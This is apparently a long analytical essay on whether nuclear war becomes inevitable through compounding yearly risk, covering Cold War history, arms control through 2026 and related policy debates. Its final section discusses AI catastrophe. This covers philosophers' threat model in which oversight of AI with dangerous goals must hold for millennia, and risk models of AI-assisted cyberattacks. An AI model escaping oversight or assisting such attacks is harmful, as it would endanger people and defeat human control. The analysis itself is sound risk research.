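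After the crisis, the two governments set up their hotline, and the United States fitted locks to its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. In the late 1960s, after several bombers had crashed with hydrogen bombs on board or accidentally dropped them, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air at all times. In 1972, the superpowers agreed for the first time to limit their strategic forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and an interim agreement limited long-range missiles. Each side could now predict the other's forces better and had less reason to plan for the worst.

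Each of these measures dealt with a specific danger, but nobody knows how much they lowered the overall risk. Confrontations continued. McNamara said that the 1967 Arab–Israeli war "damn near" led to war between the superpowers, and the Soviet Union made threats during the 1973 war. Hellman and the international relations experts he consulted thought the 1962 crisis was more dangerous than any other Cold War incident. Their judgement is the best evidence that the risk fell afterwards.

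### The early 1980s

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and relations between the superpowers became much more hostile. The Soviets were already replacing older missiles aimed at Europe with the three-warhead SS-20, and NATO responded by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile fired from West Germany reaches the Soviet Union sooner than one fired from America, so Soviet leaders had less time to check an alarm. In September 1983, Soviet forces mistook a South Korean airliner for a spy plane and shot it down, killing 269 people. The Petrov false alarm and Able Archer followed within three months.

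That year the Pentagon also ran a war game called Proud Prophet. The players were supposed to keep the war limited, but it escalated until hundreds of millions of people had died. The game is evidence about how a war might escalate, but not about how likely one was to start. The National Academies committee knew of no assessment of how much the new missiles in Europe had changed the risk.

The danger then fell without another crisis like the one in 1962. Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva in 1985. Two years later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated the SS-20s and the Pershing IIs and let each side inspect the other's sites.

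### The end of the Cold War

As the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, President George H. W. Bush pledged to eliminate American battlefield nuclear weapons and stopped keeping bombers ready for immediate take-off. Gorbachev soon announced similar steps. As a result, fewer officers near a front line had nuclear weapons, and fewer bomber crews were waiting for an order to fly. The end of the political rivalry probably reduced the risk even more, because it removed most of the disputes that could have led to a crisis.

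The Soviet collapse also created new dangers. A coup attempt in 1991 and the shelling of the Russian parliament in 1993 raised doubts about political control of the arsenal, and thieves began to smuggle nuclear material. The United States paid for much of the work to secure and dismantle the weapons. Its own nuclear strategy changed less than its relations with Russia did. After a 1994 review, it kept many missiles on high alert and preserved the option to launch on warning of an attack.

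Russian and NATO troops came close to fighting at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999. A British general refused an order from his American superior, telling him, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Hellman suggests, as a first guess, a 50% chance that another officer in the British general's place would have obeyed, since one of the two generals was willing to take the risk.

The 1990s and 2000s were probably safer than the decades before them, but the case for this rests on better relations and milder crises. The National Academies committee found few, if any, unclassified studies of how the 1991 initiatives affected the risk of war.

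### Arsenal size and the chance of war

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. The chance of war may not have fallen nearly as much. The worst crisis, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, came 24 years before the peak, and relations were already improving when warheads peaked, a year after the 1985 Geneva summit. The United States had a far larger arsenal than the Soviet Union in 1962, but Nye writes in The Strategist that even the slightest prospect of nuclear war deterred Kennedy.

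The number of weapons mainly affects how destructive a war would be, and not proportionally. India and Pakistan have roughly 300 weapons between them, and Hellman cites studies in which a war between them kills up to a billion people, mostly because ash and dust block sunlight and crops fail worldwide.

The way countries deploy their weapons has more influence on the chance of war. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. A missile with ten warheads can destroy five others like it, which carry 50 warheads in total, so the side that strikes first gains an advantage. If every missile carries only one warhead, the attacker has to use two missiles to destroy one. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia decided not to implement it after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic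 Missile Treaty.

### South Asia and North Korea

Each new nuclear state adds to the number of possible nuclear wars. Two states form one pair and nine form 36, although most pairs, such as Britain and France, have no serious dispute. India and Pakistan do, and they fought a war in Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. The Friday Times' *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium In South Asia?* (2026) describes the "stability–instability paradox", in which each side's ability to retaliate makes a major nuclear war less likely but a limited conventional war more likely. The paradox can't fully explain their fighting, since they had fought three wars before 1998.

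In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Pakistan could have mistaken the attacks for an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The episode fits both halves of the paradox. Hellman expects a nuclear war in South Asia to raise the risk of one between the United States and Russia or China.

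North Korea froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement, but the agreement collapsed and the country held its first nuclear test in 2006. It may now have about 60 warheads. The National Academies committee used a false alarm in Hawaii to explain one danger. When officials there mistakenly announced a North Korean missile attack in January 2018, other sensors showed that nothing was coming, the officials admitted their mistake immediately, and Washington didn't expect an attack on Hawaii. A similar alarm in North Korea would be more dangerous because the country relies on radar with less backup, its officers might be afraid to admit a mistake, and its leaders might find an American attack easy to believe.

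### Hellman's estimate for Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised the risk of fighting between Russian and NATO forces. That October, Hellman put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a month while the war lasted, roughly ten times his estimate for the years before the war. He pointed out that American intelligence had helped Ukraine sink the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and kill about a dozen Russian generals. He also cited William Perry, who thought the use of a nuclear weapon was more likely than in 1962, and experts who wanted the United States to attack Russian forces if Russia used one.

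These are good reasons to think the risk rose, but none implies that it rose tenfold. There was also evidence of restraint. President Biden, for example, resisted calls for a no-fly zone, which would have brought American and Russian forces into direct combat.

Hellman compared his estimated risk of 1% a month to pulling the trigger of a six-chambered revolver once a year. This overstates his estimate, because 1% a month compounds to 11.4% a year, while one pull carries a 16.7% risk. He had calculated one pull every 15 months and rounded that to a year, but compounding gives one every 18 months.

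By November 2026 the invasion was nearing its fifth anniversary, as Croucher (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. A fair test of Hellman's estimate covers about 50 months, from October 2022 to November 2026. It excludes the first months of the invasion because he already knew they had passed without a nuclear war.

| Assumed risk during the war | Chance of no full-scale nuclear war in 50 months |
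|---|---|
| 1% a year (Hellman's pre-war estimate) | 96% |
| 1% a month | 61% |
| One pull of the trigger a year | 47% |
| 10% a month | 0.5% |

The absence of a nuclear exchange so far favours Hellman's pre-war rate over his estimate of 1% a month by only 1.6 to 1, so it counts slightly against that estimate but is far from refuting it. At 1% a month, the war would have to last nearly 25 years before the chance of no nuclear exchange fell below 5%. Hellman also wrote that someone might argue for 10% a month, which is no longer credible.

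### Arms control in 2025 and 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the two arsenals are now without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). Trump said he wanted a new treaty instead, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations.

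The US-Russia treaty's cap on warheads mostly limited how destructive a war could be, while other parts of the treaty probably did more to reduce the chance of one. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists 18 inspections a year, two data exchanges a year, and notifications of missile launches, which make it harder to mistake a test for an attack. Much of this protection ended before the treaty lapsed, because Russia stopped the inspections and notifications during the war in Ukraine.

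The expiry could still raise the chance of war later. SIPRI expects Russia to expand its deployed forces mainly by putting more warheads on each missile. Doing this with land-based missiles would increase the incentive to strike first. SIPRI estimates that the world's usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in 2025, and China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. SIPRI's researchers also warn that governments are losing the diplomatic channels they would use to manage a crisis.

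Meanwhile, wars between states have become more common. SIPRI (2026) counted six in 2025, up from three in 2024. Four of the six involved at least one nuclear-armed state, though only the conflict between India and Pakistan had nuclear-armed states on both sides.

In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev made a similar statement in 1985, but they followed it about two years later with a treaty that eliminated weapons and allowed inspections.

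### An illustrative history

The next table assigns each period a yearly risk. The figures are invented to match the rises and falls described above, and they are not estimates. The last column gives each period's share of the total hazard.

| Period | Yearly risk | Chance of no war in the period | Share of total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–61 | 2% | 86.8% | 20% |
| 1962 | 10% | 90.0% | 15% |
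| 1963–89 | 1% | 76.2% | 38% |
| 1990–2021 | 0.3% | 90.8% | 13% |
| 2022–26 | 2% | 90.4% | 14% |
| All 72 years | – | 48.9% | 100% |

A flat risk of 1% a year would give a 48.5% chance of no war over the same 72 years. The two histories fit the record equally well, so the absence of war doesn't help us choose between them. But someone who believes the risk was flat expects 1% next year, while someone who believes it changed starts from 2% and has to ask how it will change next.

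| Risk from 2027 | Next 10 years | Next 80 years | All future time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1% | 9.6% | 55% | 100% |
| Stays at 2% | 18.3% | 80% | 100% |
| Returns to 0.3% immediately | 3.0% | 21% | 100% |
| 2% for five more years, then 0.3% | 11.0% | 28% | 100% |
| Starts at 2% and falls by 5% a year | 14.9% | 33% | 33% |

Over 80 years, the risk depends far more on whether the world returns to something like the 1990s than on today's exact rate. The last row, where the rate keeps falling, is the only one that avoids eventual war.

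The invented history also shows the danger of projecting a decline. An analyst in 2021 who knew these yearly risks could have seen that they had fallen from 2% to 0.3% in 60 years, or by about 3% of their level each year. If that decline had continued, the chance of war over all future time would have been about 9%, but the next five years alone carried a risk of 9.6%.

### Learning and forgetting

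This history gives some support to Nye's argument that a frightening crisis makes people more careful. The hotline and the weapon locks followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the end of airborne alerts followed a series of accidents. Hellman, who is more pessimistic than Nye, thinks the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 taught Kennedy to question his military advisers, which helped him resist their calls to attack Cuba in 1962. Governments can also learn without a near-disaster. Gorbachev said research on nuclear winter had influenced his work on arms reductions.

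Many of the lessons arguably didn't last. Improvements built into equipment, such as locks and missile submarines, have survived changes of government, but agreements have been more fragile because one side can abandon them when relations worsen. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, START II and New START are all gone. Leaders with no memory of 1962 may also take decades without nuclear war as proof that crises are safe. According to Hellman, a dispute over Russian bombers in Cuba nearly became a full-blown crisis in 2008.

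Counting incidents doesn't show a clear trend. Excluding war games, Hellman lists 10 dangerous episodes during the Cold War besides the Cuban missile crisis, and 12 from 1990 through the invasion of Ukraine. The two periods are about equally long, so his lists don't show that such episodes have become rarer. But he didn't choose the incidents systematically, and they range from a false alarm to the expansion of NATO.

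Crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 are too rare to show a trend. It was the only one before 1990, and there has been either one or none since, depending on how dangerous the war in Ukraine has been. Even if there has been none, a single crisis had to fall either before or after 1990, so its date is very little evidence of a decline.

The evidence doesn't establish either learning or forgetting as a long-term trend. The risk was very probably lower in the 1990s than around 1960, and higher after the invasion of Ukraine than just before it. So the danger can fall for decades, but the inevitability argument fails only if the decline continues indefinitely, and this one ended in 2022 at the latest.

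## The argument in public campaigns and in policy

Since the 1980s, campaigners have used the compounding argument to call for an end to war, the abolition of nuclear weapons and a scientific study of the risk, but only the study has been done.

### Beyond War

In 1980 Hellman joined a "quest for meaning" group led by Harry Rathbun, a Stanford professor, and his wife Emilia. The group responded to growing tension between the superpowers by campaigning for a world "beyond war", according to Stanford Magazine's *How Risky Is Deterrence?* (2008). Hellman intended his 1985 proof to show why anything short of that would be inadequate.

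Relations between the superpowers improved within a few years, though it is hard to tell whether Beyond War contributed. Public interest in disarmament then faded along with the danger. By the campaign's own logic, that interest should have continued, because even a lower annual risk adds up over time if it never falls further. Hellman later said that "at best we had bequeathed the reckoning to our children".

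### The Canberra Commission

The Australian government set up the Canberra Commission in November 1995, while France was carrying out unpopular nuclear tests in the Pacific. Its 17 members included Robert McNamara, the former American defence secretary, and General Lee Butler, who had commanded America's nuclear forces. The Canberra Commission (1996) concluded that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons "in perpetuity" and never using them "defies credibility".

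This is the compounding argument without a yearly risk figure. The commissioners applied the claim to nuclear weapons in general in their summary, but only to "large numbers" of them in the main text, so the main text's version doesn't extend to small arsenals.

The claim was only part of their case for abolition. They argued that nuclear weapons have no military use against a similarly armed opponent except to deter it, and that countries that keep them encourage others to get them. They considered the case for deterrence largely circular, because nobody would need to deter a nuclear attack if nobody had nuclear weapons.

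The commissioners set no deadline for abolition, but they listed steps governments could take immediately, including removing nuclear forces from alert, storing warheads separately from missiles, and promising not to use nuclear weapons first. These steps would be worth considering even if nuclear war were not inevitable.

The Australian government that took office before the report came out presented it to the United Nations but did not promote it, for fear of straining the alliance with the United States. The nuclear powers' reactions ranged from dismissive to sceptical. Peace and Health Blog's *Thirty years on* (2026) concludes that none of the recommendations has been implemented. This slightly overstates the failure, since the commissioners asked for more talks on cutting American and Russian arsenals, and such talks led to New START. But both countries still keep missiles on high alert.

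### The 2008 petition

In 2007 Hellman decided that the debate was stuck. People like him found the danger so obvious that they had never bothered to analyse it, while others looked at six decades without a world war and thought the risk was close to zero. He thought an estimate of the risk might help the two sides agree.

The resulting petition asked scientists around the world to carry out "in-depth risk analyses of nuclear deterrence" and to raise the alarm if the results justified it. Its seven prominent signatories included two Nobel laureates at Stanford, the economist Kenneth Arrow and the physicist Martin Perl; Donald Kennedy, the university's former president; William Kays, its former dean of engineering; and Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency.

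The petition took no position on abolition or a nuclear test ban. Hellman saw this as an advantage, because defenders of existing policy could reject a test ban as too risky but could hardly say the same of a study. He hoped the studies would show whether society was right to do so little, draw attention to the problem if it wasn't, and identify how deterrence was most likely to fail.

This was more cautious than his 1985 position. If war were certain whatever the yearly risk, nobody would need to measure that risk. The petition still leaned towards one answer, since it included instructions for scientists if the risk turned out to be unacceptable but none if it turned out to be low.

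### The ban treaty

The humanitarian campaign against nuclear weapons focused on their effects on people. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014, and 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. According to the Peace and Health Blog, the Canberra report was a core reference during the negotiations.

The compounding argument was secondary in the case for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In June 2017, while governments were negotiating the treaty, CounterPunch (2017) published an article in which disarmament campaigners, including Hellman, gave their views on the probability of nuclear war. The article argued that past close calls cast doubt on whether the threat of retaliation can prevent nuclear war "indefinitely". But someone who considers any use of nuclear weapons intolerable doesn't need to know whether the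 risk is 1% or 0.1% a year, and a ban sets no acceptable level of risk above zero.

The treaty came into force in 2021 with 86 signatories. Nye points out in the original version of his essay, published by Project Syndicate, that none of the nine nuclear-armed states had signed, so the treaty has not directly removed any weapons. Its supporters hope it will strengthen the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The treaty's own scientific advisers warned of "a renewed and growing danger" in a statement on the 80th anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, quoted in Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war*.

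### Section 1674

Hellman told Stanford Magazine that no president would touch nuclear deterrence without a public outcry, but his proposal reached Congress without one. In June 2008, Hellman began a series of conversations with James Scouras, then chief scientist of an office in the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Scouras (2021) writes in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that Hellman's proposal "ultimately led to" a study ordered by Congress.

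Section 1674 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019) required the secretary of defence to commission the study from the National Academy of Sciences. The US Congress wanted to know whether a "risk assessment framework" could be applied to nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, what quantitative and other methods could contribute, and what assumptions about nuclear risk lay behind American strategy. It did not ask how large the risk was or what level would be acceptable.

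Hellman urged the committee to answer both questions, and then to ask how to reduce the risk if it was too high. He suggested starting with full-scale war. If a terrorist bomb would kill 100,000 people and a full-scale war would kill a billion, the bomb would have to be more than 10,000 times as likely as the war to pose the greater risk.

He also wanted the committee to set a maximum acceptable probability, perhaps as a range based on experts' opinions. He suggested that this limit could fall over time, because a yearly risk that is acceptable for a decade might not be acceptable for a century. Yearly risks compound, so if a society would accept a total risk of 1%, the yearly limit is about 0.1% for a decade, 0.01% for a century and 0.001% for a thousand years.

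The National Academies committee set no limit and published no overall estimate. Its first report, in 2023, was about methods and favoured narrower questions. In the public summary of its second report, the committee found that American agencies often analyse parts of the nuclear risk but rarely the overall risk. It said the government must prioritise developing specific assessments of the risk of nuclear use. The full second report is secret, so outsiders can't rule out that it contains a figure.

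### Whether any government has set a limit

No government is known to have since adopted a yearly figure for the risk of full-scale nuclear war or a maximum acceptable risk. American officials used yearly figures during the Cold War as estimates and planning assumptions rather than limits.

Britain's national risk register includes the UK Cabinet Office's entry *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, which covers the risk that a state launches a nuclear strike because it wrongly believes an attack is imminent. The register rates likelihood on a five-point scale, from under 0.2% to over 25%. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still lists this risk.

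The scale may help emergency planners, but it is too coarse for Hellman's purpose. Its lowest band would include both a risk of 0.01% a year and one of 0.0001%, which he gives as an example of a possible limit. The entry also excludes any war involving Britain, and the scale doesn't indicate what likelihood would be unacceptable.

### Schlesinger and McNamara

Hellman cites two former American defence secretaries to show why a limit is needed. In a 2009 interview, James Schlesinger said the United States would need a strong nuclear deterrent for decades at least and, in his judgement, "more or less in perpetuity". In the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*, McNamara warned that if fallible people keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, the combination "will destroy nations".

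Hellman takes Schlesinger to mean the risk is acceptable. But Schlesinger may only have thought the alternatives were worse, which he could have believed even if the risk was 1% a year. McNamara's warning, like Hellman's proof, holds unless the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. Anyone who wants a deterrent in perpetuity must therefore either expect that decline or accept an eventual war.

Governments still make plans like Schlesinger's. *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (UK government, 2026) describes the deterrent as the cornerstone of British defence and a safeguard for generations to come.

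### Whether numbers persuade

Vint Cerf, an old friend of Hellman's who co-invented the internet's basic protocols, agrees that the risk of nuclear war is unacceptable but doubts that numbers are the way to convince people. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) sets out their disagreement in companion articles for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Hellman argues that nobody can judge between general statements like Schlesinger's and McNamara's. With even a rough number, each side has to defend something specific. Someone who thinks a 0.1% annual risk is acceptable, for example, can say so, and others can decide whether they agree. He asks people who reject numbers whether we can responsibly bet humanity's existence on a strategy with a completely unknown risk of failure.

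Cerf replies that many people find mathematical arguments confusing, and that others can twist an estimate to support whatever they want. Even if a study produced an alarmingly high figure, some would dispute it. He prefers a comparison of Hellman's. In it, a man wearing a vest full of explosives sits down next to you and explains that he isn't a suicide bomber, because the only two buttons are in Washington and Moscow. You would still get away as fast as you could. Cerf asks why society has stayed in its seat for decades just because the vest hasn't exploded yet.

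The vest is more memorable than a percentage but less useful for deciding what to do, because it would be frightening even if the chance of an explosion were one in a billion. The man also offers nothing in return for the danger, whereas supporters of deterrence believe it prevents attacks. Cerf concludes that "any positive risk" of a global nuclear war is unacceptable, but that standard can't help a government choose between policies that all carry some risk. Nye argues that reducing the chance of an all-out catastrophe requires accepting some risk.

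### From a compounding risk to a policy

The risks of a disarmed world would compound too, so the compounding risk of deterrence doesn't by itself show that abolition is safer. The Canberra commissioners admitted that no verification system provides absolute certainty, so a country might secretly keep some weapons. Disarmed countries would still know how to build them, and in a crisis they might race to rearm. The first to finish might be tempted to strike before the others caught up.

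Suppose that disarming carries a one-off risk t of nuclear war, followed by a yearly risk q from cheating and rearmament. If the yearly risk under deterrence is p, disarmament gives the better chance of avoiding nuclear war over n years when

(1 − t)(1 − q)^n > (1 − p)^n

The next table uses invented figures, with a 10% risk of war during disarmament.

| Yearly risk under deterrence | Yearly risk after disarmament | Time until disarmament has the lower total risk |
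|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 15 years |
| 1% | 0.9% | 104 years |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 150 years |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | Never |

In the long run, compounding favours whichever option has the lower yearly risk, but it can't show which option that is. People sometimes present the inevitability argument as if only deterrence had a yearly risk.

Scouras doubts that anyone knows even whether many changes would raise or lower the risk. If smaller arsenals would make a nuclear war less destructive, for example, leaders might be less afraid of starting one. Most experts think that fewer nuclear states means less danger, but Scouras notes that the British and French arsenals may help deter Russia by giving it more independent decision-makers to worry about. He considers complete abolition an untested gamble and prefers slow, measured cuts that keep American forces level with Russia's.

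### Conventional war

Abolition might also make large conventional wars more likely, but the evidence that nuclear weapons prevent such wars is weak. Supporters of nuclear weapons often point to a graph in the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the share of the world's population killed in wars is lower after 1945 than in any earlier period since 1600. Scouras and his colleagues found that the graph combined incompatible databases and used time periods of different lengths. When they redrew it year by year, deaths since the Second World War looked similar to those in many earlier periods. Quiet periods also tend to follow major wars, so the lull after 1945 might have happened without nuclear weapons. These problems don't show that nuclear weapons fail to prevent large wars.

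The size of the nuclear risk affects how much this matters. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war would kill a billion people and a large conventional war would kill 80 million, roughly as many as the Second World War. If abolition removed the nuclear risk completely, the following increase in conventional war would cancel out the lives saved.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Expected deaths per year | Rise in the yearly risk of conventional war that would cancel the gain |
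|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 12.5 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1.25 percentage points |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.125 percentage points |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 0.00125 percentage points |

With a nuclear war risk of 1% a year, abolishing nuclear weapons would save lives unless it caused an extra conventional world war about every eight years. The first half of the 20th century had only two world wars. With a risk of 0.0001% a year, one extra conventional world war in 80,000 years would be enough to make abolition a mistake.

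This supports Hellman's reply to people who reject new policies as too dangerous. He asks how anyone can call an alternative too risky without knowing the risk of the current policy. William Perry and Tom Collina, for example, want the United States to retire its land-based missiles, promise not to use nuclear weapons first and end the president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Other experts think such changes would make war more likely. Hellman argues that a change that would be dangerous if the current risk were 0.0001% a year might be highly desirable if it were 1%.

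He is right that the baseline matters when a policy trades one kind of danger for another, but it can't replace an estimate of what the policy would do. If retiring land-based missiles would raise the chance of nuclear war and bring no benefit, it would be a bad idea at any baseline. For a policy like this one, comparing the options, as the National Academies committee suggested, seems more useful than estimating the absolute risk.

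Some measures require less agreement about either. The European Leadership Network (2026) wants the five nuclear states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint statement supporting stronger "fail-safe" measures against accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Hellman suggests ordering officers to get approval from Washington before doing anything that risks a firefight with another nuclear power's troops. Neither proposal requires giving up deterrence. Better safeguards might lead governments to take more risks in a crisis, but this seems a smaller worry than the ones about abolition.

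### Action or despair

There is very little evidence on whether telling people that nuclear war is inevitable makes them act or give up. The National Academies committee concluded that the way analysts present a risk strongly affects how people understand and use the information, but this finding is about risk in general, not claims of inevitability. People might react quite differently to a constant risk of 1% a year, a 55% risk over 80 years, and a certainty in the long run, although all three describe the same risk.

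Anecdotes suggest that the argument can either motivate people or discourage them. The danger moved Hellman to change his field of research and campaign for decades, but people who gave up are less likely to have written about it. Several readers who commented on his exchange with Cerf preferred Cerf's approach. One liked the explosive vest analogy but added that people usually respond with apathy and denial because nobody can get away from the danger. Even committed campaigners can sound hopeless. Gareth Evans had co-chaired a commission that Australia and Japan set up to continue the Canberra Commission's work, and *The Challenge*, his 2025 paper on arms control, describes the outlook as ranging "from desolate to hopeless".

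An experiment could give a better answer. Researchers could show the yearly figure to one group, the lifetime figure to another and the claim of inevitability to a third. Half of each group would also read about a specific measure that would reduce the risk. The researchers could then count how many people in each group wrote to a politician or gave money to a campaign, and count again a few months later.

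## How AI risk is estimated and where compounding enters

In his 2022 paper on the Cuban missile crisis, Hellman traces the risks of nuclear war, climate change, cyber warfare and AI to one cause, the gap between humanity's "godlike physical power" and its "at best, irresponsible adolescent behavior". But he gives no yearly risk for AI, and a shared cause doesn't mean that nuclear and AI risk accumulate over time in the same way.

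### Oversight that must last for thousands of years

The closest AI counterpart to Hellman's inevitability argument comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
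- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI arrives with dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable any system that would act on them.

They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices.

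Compounding enters through oversight, because most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor who might miss an attack or a shutdown switch that might not work. Different AI systems would run in different places for thousands of years, so even small risks would accumulate unless the failures were perfectly correlated. The risk might also grow, because old safeguards may not work on more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that oversight would have to be almost perfect.

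If the yearly risk is constant, oversight can have at most a 0.0035% chance of fatal failure each year, or about one in 28,000, to have a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years. Even a 10% chance requires a yearly risk below 0.08%, less than a tenth of Hellman's estimate for nuclear war.

The philosophers accept that AI might itself make AI safer, but they expect the balance between danger and safety to fluctuate. A new capability will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and enough of these dangerous periods could make destruction likely even if the years between them were almost safe. They also doubt that developers would ever stop at a safe level. As long as the systems seem safe, developers will keep making them more powerful, and may give up a little control for a lot of extra power.

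### Replies to the argument

The argument about fluctuation has the same gap as Hellman's 1985 proof. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to expect dangerous periods, but no good reason to expect later ones to be as dangerous as earlier ones. If every dangerous period carries a 2% risk of destruction, the cumulative risk passes 50% after 35 periods. If the first carries 2% and each later one is 10% less dangerous than the one before, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 18%. AI could also become powerful enough to threaten humanity and then stop improving, which would limit the number of dangerous periods.

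Oversight might also need to last only until something better replaces it. "A world beyond war" plays the same role in Hellman's model, so the same formula applies. If oversight has a 0.5% chance of failing fatally each year, and researchers have a 4.5% chance each year of finding a permanent way to align AI, the chance of eventual destruction is 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5), or 10%. Cappelen and colleagues leave little room for this possibility because their estimate of the chance that oversight works assumes that alignment has already failed. They could count a future in which researchers solve alignment later as a success for alignment, but then the chance of alignment would depend on oversight holding in the meantime.

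The philosophers' best answer is probably that developers would use any safe period to build something more dangerous. That is plausible for companies in a race, but accidents could change how they behave, as the Cuban missile crisis changed how governments behaved. The philosophers themselves think an accident could lead to a ban on more powerful AI, though they point out that no lesson from a technological accident has yet lasted a thousand years.

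### How much compounding adds

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the overall probability of destruction by multiplying together each of the four protections' chances of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for several imaginary forecasters. The last column below gives each total if oversight is certain to fail eventually and the other three protections, where they work, are permanent.

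| Forecaster | Chance of destruction | If oversight is certain to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| "Alignment fan" | 21.6% | 36% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 47.9% | 53.2% |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 72.9% |

For most of these forecasters, how oversight failures accumulate matters less than whether AI becomes extremely powerful and what goals it has. The moderate optimist gives only a 12.5% chance that humanity will ever have to rely on oversight, so the total risk can't exceed that, however long the period. But bans can lapse, and the philosophers think fallible bottlenecks also threaten alignment. If none of the protections is permanent, compounding affects all of them and the total risk could be much higher.

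The philosophers consider the strong optimist's view unreasonable and put the chance of destruction at 5% or more. Their table shows how much the estimate depends on the inputs, but it contains no evidence for any particular input.

### Totals without dates

Published forecasts of AI catastrophe are usually totals like these, for a century or for the whole future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a catastrophe probability to come with a defined event, a deployment context and a time span. Hellman makes a similar demand for nuclear war. But even a forecast that meets this standard doesn't imply a yearly rate, because the same total risk could be spread over the period in very different ways.

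Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe from 2027 to 2100. The next table shows four patterns that fit.

| Timing of the risk | Risk in 2027 | 2027–2036 | By 2100 | By 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same every year | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% | 22% |
| Spread evenly over the 2030s, then zero | 0% | 7.1% | 10% | 10% |
| All in 2050 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Doubles every ten years | 0.005% | 0.06% | 10% | Over 99.9% |

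Converting the 10% to a constant 0.14% a year would underestimate the next decade's risk fivefold if the second pattern is right, and overestimate it more than twentyfold if the fourth is. A constant rate was a reasonable first guess for nuclear forecasts because the weapons have existed for decades, but it is a poor guess for AI, which may not yet be able to cause the catastrophe in question.

The moderate optimist's 6.25% has the same problem. Spread evenly over 3,000 years, it comes to about 0.2% for the next century. But Cappelen and colleagues think AI with roughly human-level abilities will arrive soon, so most of the 6.25% could fall within that century.

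Part of the total risk may be a one-time uncertainty rather than an annual rate. If "10%" means a 10% chance that current alignment methods won't work on extremely powerful AI, we may find out whether they work from the first few such systems. Surviving those systems would then remove most of the risk, whereas a year without nuclear war removes very little.

### Chains of events in cyberattacks

Some researchers now model particular AI dangers in detail. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as laying out the steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and severe the harm is. They found that public estimates mostly measure what AI models can do. A model's score on a hacking test is only one input to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and against whom.

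The most developed example concerns criminals and governments that use AI to attack computers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each combines four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The team first estimated these factors without AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion between them. The team also used language models to simulate experts and produce many more estimates. The AI available at the time increased the estimated damage in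 seven of the nine risk models. The simulated experts' estimates of total damage were lower than the human experts' estimates, especially for more capable AI. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

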